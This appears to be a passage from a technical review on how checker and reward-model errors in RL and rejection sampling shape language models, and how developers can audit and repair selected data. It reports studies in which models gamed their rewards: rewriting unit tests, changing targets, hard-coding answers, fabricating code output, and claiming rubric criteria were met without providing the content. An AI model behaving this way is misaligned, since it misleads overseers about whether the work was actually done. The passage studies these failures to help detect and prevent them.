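Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error in a controlled experiment with online RL. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps. The researchers knew the right answers and deliberately added errors to the checker. With a perfect checker, training raised both models' accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

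Random checker errors mostly delayed learning, although Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo ended with lower performance when the checker randomly rejected half of the correct answers. Rejecting correct answers in one common format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector.

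False positives did more harm when a trigger word caused them. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model used "Certainly" as a polite opening to mostly correct arithmetic, but when the trigger was "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

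To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They scored every output by its true correctness relative to the others for the same question, then averaged this score over the outputs that contained the trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers and found that the outcome depended on the trigger's conditional advantage and on how common the trigger was initially.

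| Trigger before training | Outputs with it are usually better than average | Outputs with it are usually worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger can spread, and accuracy levels off | The trigger fades with little effect |

Accuracy levels off because, once nearly every output contains the trigger, nearly all outputs get the same reward and GRPO-style weights are close to zero. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. Limiting that range to one side of the right answer lowered the initial error rate but made the trained models worse, probably because it pushed them to over- or underestimate.

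*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a similar contrast in 15 runs of online RL. As the rate of random errors rose, true reward fell gradually and then levelled off. With a verifier that accepted too readily, measured reward started to diverge from true reward in the first steps.

Models can also learn triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite an online RL study whose language-model judge tended to approve stock openings. In that study, 94.26% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

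Some false positives are systematic but hard to exploit. In one online RL study, weak tests in MBPP raised the training reward by 8.37 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys can do more damage. Replacing reference answers with the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

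Models' tolerance of random errors is also limited. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, close to the 75.85% it reached without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

With only a few rounds of fine-tuning, a trigger that raises the chance of acceptance should still become more common, since the recurrence requires only selection and imitation. A complete collapse after one round is unlikely unless the trigger already dominates the accepted outputs. A rare trigger that accompanies bad answers might be more persistent than in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, because filtering keeps every output that contains it and never trains against similar outputs that fail. Adapting to false negatives should be harder, because a checker that rejects English, for example, would leave almost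 no training data unless the model already wrote some correct answers in another language.

### Learning to exploit tests

A flaw can also enter during fine-tuning and spread only later, during RL. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task to measure this. The model must combine a set of numbers arithmetically to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate check, which the researchers never used as a training reward, shows whether the expression is right.

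Eight models were first trained with online RL alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test, and the other six got better at the real task.

In a second experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were exploits, which o4-mini sometimes used when it couldn't solve the problem. The researchers took the models that had not exploited the test, fine-tuned them on this set, and then trained them with online RL.

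After fine-tuning, the models exploited the test in almost none of their outputs. This would be expected if they copied the 1.2% share of exploits in their training data, and a check of 200 outputs would find only two or three cases. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to exploit the test in 80% to 90% of their outputs and got worse at solving the real task. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same training data, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

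When the researchers removed the exploits from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout RL. This is good evidence that the exploits, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the problem. The form of the exploit also carried over. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered exploitation through RL alone, changed the target.

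To test the effect of the share of exploits separately from dataset size, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 solutions with 5%, 10% or 20% exploits. They trained three smaller models on these sets, again followed by RL. Larger shares generally led to earlier exploitation. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploitation rate of about 80% with all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the smallest share and between 45% and 52% with the larger two.

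The tendency also appeared on HumanEval, where the models could see some tests but not others. A language-model judge checked the programs that passed the visible tests for exploits such as hard-coded answers. The rate of exploits for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before training to 41% after fine-tuning and RL. These rates are approximate because the judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial. The models had learned to rewrite tests, and here they hard-coded answers, so they seem to have learned something more general than a single exploit.

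The fine-tuning data came from a stronger model, o4-mini, rather than the trained models, but the filter was the same as in rejection sampling with unit tests. The filter hardly changed the share of exploits because nearly all of o4-mini's solutions passed. If only 30% of the honest solutions had passed, as in the hard case of the recurrence, it would have roughly tripled the share of exploits.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a related pattern with rubrics for science questions. A model was fine-tuned on responses that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric, then trained using online RL with a language-model judge. It increasingly claimed to meet the criteria without providing the required content. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its responses. When the judge was told to ignore these claims and regraded the flagged responses, the model's overall score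 fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

A second model first learned from a teacher through on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own outputs with the teacher's guidance. After RL, only 1.7% of its responses were flagged, and its score barely changed on regrading. The two models differed in their whole initial training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's wording. But it does suggest that claims of compliance can spread from fine-tuning data, just as exploits of a test can.

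Removing every exploit may not be enough if the reasoning still discusses exploiting the tests. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case. The prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it did so in 28% of its outputs.

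The researchers drew ten samples per problem and kept only outputs that did not special-case a test. A language model graded the outputs, and manual checks caught two or three more exploits, leaving 146 examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the encouraging instruction in the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model exploited the tests more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompt, fine-tuning on the same outputs reduced exploitation.

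The reasoning before each program probably explains the increase. It mentioned the tests in half of the selected examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. The supervised loss covers this reasoning as well as the program. Trained without the instruction, the model learned to think about passing the tests unprompted. The researchers did not test this explanation directly by training on the programs alone.

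Training on the same examples increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often exploited the tests before training. In every case, removing the instruction led to more exploitation than keeping it. The evidence covers only one small coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains why current commercial models exploit tests.

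Ordinary rejection sampling uses the same prompt for sampling and training, so it should avoid this problem. Rationalization in STaR doesn't avoid it, because the model generates reasoning with the answer in the prompt and is then trained on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. Developers make the same change when they add hints or special instructions to get more acceptable samples, then remove them for training.

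### Less variety and fewer hard problems

Selection can narrow a model even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose a model uses two valid methods equally often for some type of problem, and the first succeeds in 60% of attempts and the second in 40%. The first method's odds rise by half in each round, by the recurrence, and after five rounds it accounts for 88% of attempts. The second method may be the only one that works on some harder problems. Chance also removes rare methods. If a method appears in 1% of accepted solutions and developers keep ten per problem, about 90% of problems will have no example of it.

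Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy and solution diversity over nine rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning of Mistral-7B on MATH, with 32 samples per problem. When only the answer was checked, single-attempt accuracy kept improving, though more and more slowly, while the share of correct solutions with distinct equations fell sharply. The chance of finding at least one correct solution among many samples first rose, then fell almost to the level of a model trained only on human-written solutions.

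Adding a reward model that scored each reasoning step preserved the variety of solutions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the answer favours similar lines of reasoning, whereas the reward model selected good solutions of different kinds. A learned scorer can therefore help even when the answer key is accurate.

Xiong and colleagues also compared variety in rejection sampling and online RL by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. RAFT++ lost entropy much faster than GRPO. It also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to RAFT++ not training on rejected outputs. Lowering the probability of a failed attempt makes its alternatives more likely, while training only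 on successes concentrates probability on what already works.

Another run used a looser limit on how much a RAFT++ update could raise a token's probability, but kept the limit on decreases. Entropy became more stable, and the model did better in the later stages of training. Part of the disadvantage of ignoring rejected outputs may therefore come from how the update limits changes in probability.

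Hard problems drop out of the training data simply because the model rarely solves them. Yao and colleagues point out that when nearly all of a model's samples are wrong, it takes a great many to get one that passes. At a pass rate of 0.5%, 32 samples contain a correct solution only 15% of the time. GRPO has the same difficulty, because when every sample in a group fails, their weights are all zero. Both GRPO and repeated rejection sampling can return to the problem as the model improves, but they then depend on the model still producing varied attempts.

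A single round of rejection sampling does not necessarily reduce the variety of a model's outputs. A model that He and colleagues fine-tuned on passing programs solved more problems within ten attempts than before, although its single-attempt accuracy fell. In chat, best-of-n selection keeps a reply to every prompt, so hard requests stay in the training set. The model can still get worse at them, as Llama 2-Chat did at rhyming poems.

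## Auditing and repairing a selected training set

Rejection sampling produces a dataset before training starts, so developers can measure its errors and remove some of them before they train on it. Every output in the set has already passed the scorer's check, so developers need to audit the set against a different standard.

### Auditing checked solutions

To calculate each prompt's pass rate, developers need the number of solutions generated and the number accepted. They group the prompts by pass rate and grade a random sample of solutions from each group. A person can solve the problem independently or read every step, and a larger test suite can check programs. The graded solutions should come from the final training set, because removing duplicates or ranking solutions changes the share of errors.

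Graders should not know which group a solution came from, or they may mark solutions to hard problems more harshly. Having two people grade some of the same solutions shows how often graders disagree. Language-model judges are cheaper, but in *Mining or Synthesis?* they flagged far fewer solutions than people did.

Suppose 30 of 200 solutions turn out to be wrong. The estimated error share is e = 15%, so precision is 85%. With m solutions graded and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share runs between

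(e + z²/2m ± z·√(e(1 − e)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

or from 10.7% to 20.6%. The table shows an invented audit of 10,000 solutions.

| Pass rate of the prompt | Solutions in the set | Wrong among 200 graded | Share wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 6,000 | 4 | 2% (0.8% to 5.0%) |
| 10% to 50% | 3,000 | 30 | 15% (10.7% to 20.6%) |
| Below 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 45% (38.3% to 51.9%) |

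Weighting the groups by size gives an overall error rate of 10.2%, plus or minus about two percentage points. Solutions to the hardest prompts make up a tenth of the set but account for 44% of its errors. A simple random sample of 200 would have included only about 20 of these solutions.

A small share of errors can still be dangerous. In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, exploits made up 1.2% of the fine-tuning data that later led models to exploit tests. A random sample of 200 examples would miss all of them about 9% of the time. Otherwise, it would usually contain a few, which a developer might dismiss. A program can search the whole set for known signs of exploits, such as edits to the test file.

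Developers also need to grade some rejected solutions, especially on prompts where nothing passed, because filtering drops those prompts entirely. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale and produced the 38.5% figure mentioned earlier. Two language models regraded the rejected answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both approved it. The researchers then read 200 of the approved answers and found one mistake. They did not do the same check on the unapproved answers, so the models may have missed other correct ones.

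Early in one online RL run, the checker found no correct output for about 50% of prompts, but regrading reduced this to 35%. A filter using that checker would have lost about 15% of prompts because of the checker's errors.

A small trial is a better guide than precision alone to whether a selected set is worth training on. Developers can fine-tune one copy of the model on the selected set, another on random samples for the same prompts, and a third on the selected set without its hardest group. They then compare the three on new problems, using a stronger check than the one that selected the data. Gupta and Joshi cite an online RL study in which judges at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are not cutoffs for a filtered dataset, because accuracy differs from precision and RL also trains the model on rejected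 outputs.

### Auditing chat responses

For chat data, people compare the selected response with another drawn at random from the samples for the same prompt. They see the two in random order, without knowing which was selected, and choose the better one or call a tie. If the selected responses win 120 of 200 comparisons with no ties, their win rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 53.1% to 66.5%. With 106 wins, the interval would include 50%, so the reward model might be no better than choosing at random.

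Even a very good reward model can't win every comparison, because people disagree. Having two people judge the same pairs shows roughly how high the win rate could be. Developers should also calculate the win rate separately for each type of request, since a good overall figure can hide a weakness such as Llama 2-Chat's trouble with rhyming poems.

A program can measure changes in style across the whole set by comparing each selected response with the average of all the samples for its prompt in length, headings, bullet points and emoji. A shift towards longer responses is not necessarily an error, because longer ones may be more helpful. The human comparisons between responses of similar length help to show whether it is. If selected responses win 60% of all comparisons but only 51% of the length-matched ones, most of their advantage is associated with length. Developers then need to check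 whether the extra text is useful.

### Repairing a checker's selections

Developers can rerun the accepted programs on better tests and delete those that fail, without drawing new samples. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an audit of 16 samples per task predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false positives. In another study, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Before relying on new tests, developers have to check that the tests accept a known correct program.

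Errors in an answer key need to be corrected in the key itself. In the online RL study that replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes, rechecking those answers was the only remedy that worked, according to Gupta and Joshi. For chat, tests help only with the checkable parts of a request, such as a word limit, and can't establish that a message is tactful.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reviews an answer only after the rule-based checker has rejected it. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the rejected answer as input, and returns true or false. Xu and colleagues tested it in online RL on 5,000 problems for which the checker had rejected correct answers. Using TinyV increased training time by 6%.

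| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

HardVerify-Math is the researchers' own set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain falls from 2.6 to 0.2 points for the first model and from 2.8 to 1.6 for the second.

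TinyV cannot remove wrong answers that the checker has accepted, and it may add new ones. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. That rate matters more for filtering than for RL, as an example with invented numbers shows. The checker accepts 86% of correct solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones. A second check like TinyV then accepts 90% of the correct solutions that the checker rejected and 2% of the wrong ones.

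| Chance of a correct sample | Precision, checker alone | Precision with the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 98% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 19% |

The second check yields 15% more correct solutions at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest problems the accepted set then contains about four wrong solutions for every correct one. The check is safer on prompts where most rejected samples give the same answer, since this suggests a problem with the format or the answer key. Samples that share a common mistake can produce the same pattern, so a person should look at a few cases.

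Best-of-n selection in chat ranks replies, so it has no rejected answers to recover. Ranking a good reply low does little harm if the selected one is also good. A second check could help where developers use a cutoff, as Meta did for safety.

PACE's test has the model regenerate the answer from its reasoning alone, which takes one short completion per solution. In the pen-shop solution with two mistakes that cancel out, the result depends on how much text the program removes along with the final answer. If "47 − 9 = 39" remains, the model will probably repeat 39. If the program also removes the 39 from that subtraction, the model should write 38, and the solution fails the test. A solution whose mistakes cancel out earlier in the reasoning would still pass.

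The test improved PACE's results in preference optimization, but PACE applied it only to corrections the model wrote while seeing the answer. Ordinary samples, which the model writes without seeing the answer, probably need it less. The test also doesn't suit most chat replies, which have no single final answer to regenerate.

**Caps and minimum pass rates.** Capping the number of solutions per prompt makes a training set more balanced, but not more accurate. In the earlier example of 300 easy, medium and hard problems with 32 samples each, keeping every accepted solution gives about 2,040 examples with 93% precision, but only 10% of them come from medium problems. A cap of four solutions per problem leaves about 680 examples, raises the medium problems' share to 29%, and lowers precision to 81%.

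Also requiring at least three accepted solutions per problem raises precision to 90%. This rule removes about 77 wrong solutions and 70 correct ones, all from medium and hard problems. The audit and a trial run can show whether the higher precision is worth losing those correct solutions.

*Mining or Synthesis?* gives another reason to drop rarely solved problems, which applies even if the checker makes no mistakes. Raising the success rate on a problem from α to η changes the model's output distribution by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at least

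η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − α))

Reaching 50% from 25% requires at least 0.14, and reaching it from 1% requires at least 1.61. In the paper's preference-optimization runs, the model moved 2.3 times as far from its starting point with 16 attempts per problem as with two. The run with 16 attempts also had about three times as many training pairs, which probably contributed to the difference. The bound implies that hard problems require larger changes, but not that those changes are harmful.

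Best-of-n selection in chat already keeps only one response per prompt. Dropping prompts whose best score is low works only if scores are comparable across prompts. Otherwise, people have to decide whether any of a prompt's samples is good enough.

### Repairing a reward model's selections

**Ensembles.** Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if they make different errors. In the earlier Gaussian example, where quality and error have equal variance, half of a gain in score is a gain in quality. Averaging nine models with independent errors would raise this share to 90%. If the nine reduced error only as much as two independent models would, as Gupta and Joshi report for leading judges' votes, the share would be 67%. Either way, scoring would take about nine times as much compute as with one model.

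In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of reward models and language-model judges on questions with known answers. They used best-of-100 selection for the first two sets in the table and best-of-50 for the others, without fine-tuning. The best single scorer is the one that was most accurate against the researchers' answer key.

| Questions | Random sample | Best single scorer | Plain average | FUSE |
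|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.9% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 66.8% |
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 87.2% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Mathematical Olympiad proposals | 53.3% | 59.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 54.3% |

A plain average of the scores worked well on the Olympiad problems, where the scorers were similarly accurate and made nearly independent errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, it did no better than choosing at random. The differences on that exam are small, and the test covered only 649 questions.

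FUSE gives each scorer a weight without using any correct answers. Suppose half of the outputs are correct and each scorer gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. If the scorers' errors are independent, the covariance of two scorers' verdicts is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are their accuracies. Covariances of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 among three scorers imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, provided that most scorers do better than chance. Real scorers' errors are not independent, so FUSE first chooses score thresholds that make the verdicts fit this assumption as closely as possible.

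This method would be riskier in chat. If most of the reward models favoured long replies, their agreement could be mistaken for accuracy, and FUSE might give the most weight to those with the strongest bias. Ensembles can help with checked tasks when there is no reference answer, but they add little when a reliable answer key is available.

**Pessimistic training.** A reward model may give a response a high score because the training comparisons included nothing like it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower such scores by further training the reward model on the responses it would select. At each step, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the current reward model picks one. Training then minimises

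(score of the selected response − score of a reference response) + β × loss on the human comparisons

The first part lowers the selected response's score relative to an ordinary one. The second part keeps the reward model consistent with human comparisons, so a response keeps a high score only if those comparisons support it.

The researchers tested this on summaries by Pythia-1b, a small open model. The table gives the share of selected summaries that a language-model judge preferred to a human-written summary. For an ordinary sample, the share was 25.6%.

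| n | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The pessimistic reward model picked better summaries at every n, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points at n = 16 to 2.6 at n = 128. Selection with the ordinary model did not get worse as n grew, so the experiment does not show that pessimism prevents harm from drawing too many samples. It also tested only selection, not fine-tuning on the selected summaries.

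The same researchers also ran online RL with PPO. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the pessimistic reward model led to a result of 40.8% and the ordinary one to 7.2%. With the usual penalty, the ordinary reward model did better, with 40.2% compared to 36.0%.

Pessimistic training requires sampling many responses while the reward model trains. It also cannot remove a preference for length that the human comparisons support, because doing so would raise the second part of the loss. The method could work for a learned verifier in mathematics, using correctness labels instead of preferences. A checking program has no scores to lower, but developers can look for wrong solutions that pass and write tests to catch them.

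**Length-matched selection.** If the audit shows that selected replies win only when they are longer, developers can choose the best-scoring reply from the middle half of the samples by length. This requires no extra scoring, but it leaves fewer replies to choose from and can exclude answers that need to be long. Repeating the human comparison would show whether the new selections are better. With an answer check, length matching is useful only if a second rule ranks the accepted solutions, because the check itself does not favour longer ones.

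**Retraining on new samples.** Developers can keep a reward model up to date by retraining it on human comparisons of new samples, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat. Comparisons between high-scoring responses are especially useful because best-of-n selection depends on how the reward model ranks them. Collecting human judgements is expensive, and Meta's results do not isolate the benefit of retraining.

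Gupta and Joshi cite more direct evidence from mathematics, an online RL study in which researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject text that had previously fooled it. The average number of false positives over ten runs fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. A new search still found text that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining can therefore help learned scorers in both settings, but one round is not enough. When the checker is a program, developers can add a test or rule for each new failure.

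### Correctness first, reward model second

Some requests, such as explaining the pen-shop problem to a ten-year-old, have a right answer but can be written well or badly. A program first removes the explanations that do not end with the answer 39, and a reward model then chooses the clearest of the rest. The program takes little enough compute to run on every sample, so the reward model only has to score those that pass.

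Whether the correctness check runs before or after the reward model affects how many prompts yield an example. If 6.4% of samples pass the check, running it first on 32 samples per prompt leaves at least one correct sample for 88% of prompts. If the reward model first picked one sample per prompt, and its scores were unrelated to correctness, only 6.4% of prompts would yield an example.

Choosing among accepted solutions with a reward model can increase the share of wrong solutions that passed the checker, so this pipeline needs its own audit. For each of 200 prompts with several accepted solutions, a grader examines the reward model's choice and a random accepted solution without knowing which is which. Suppose only the reward model's choice is wrong on 24 prompts, and only the random one is wrong on 10. If the reward model were just as likely as random selection to pick a wrong solution,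 a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2.4% of the time.

In that case, developers can choose at random among the accepted solutions or let the reward model rank only a few of them. They should also compare the writing quality of the two sets, because the reward model's ranking is useful only if people prefer its choices.

Another method uses a process reward model only on prompts for which every output fails the answer check. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the exploitation seen in online RL when such a model supplied the reward directly. The method does not suit rejection sampling, because it would add a failed solution to the training set for each of those prompts.

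### Signs during training

The clearest warning sign is that the scorer's ratings keep rising while an independent measure levels off or falls. Developers who repeat rejection sampling can check for this after each round. They keep a fixed set of prompts out of training, sample responses to them from the new model, and record both the scorer's ratings and an independent assessment of the same outputs.

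Most of the published cases come from online RL. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic task in which the checker's reward began to diverge from true reward at about step 250, and a run with a fine-tuned language-model judge in which the divergence began at about step 450. Another study used the model's own majority answer as the reference, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. A test at the start of training would have missed all three problems.

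Average accuracy can also hide a loss of ability. In one study of self-generated rewards, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. Developers should record which problems the model can solve within several attempts, as well as its average accuracy.

Newly accepted outputs need especially careful checking. In a study of medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but other judges that did not use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric itself was therefore a poor measure of quality, and a better judge could not fix that.

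The independent measure can fail too. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. Even when two language models agree, people should read a sample of the outputs, preferably several for the same prompt, because repeated phrases are easier to notice side by side.

If the measures diverge, developers can return to the last round that passed its audit and compare its accepted outputs with the next round's. After removing the bad examples, they should fine-tune the earlier model again, because the newer one may reproduce the flaw in its samples.
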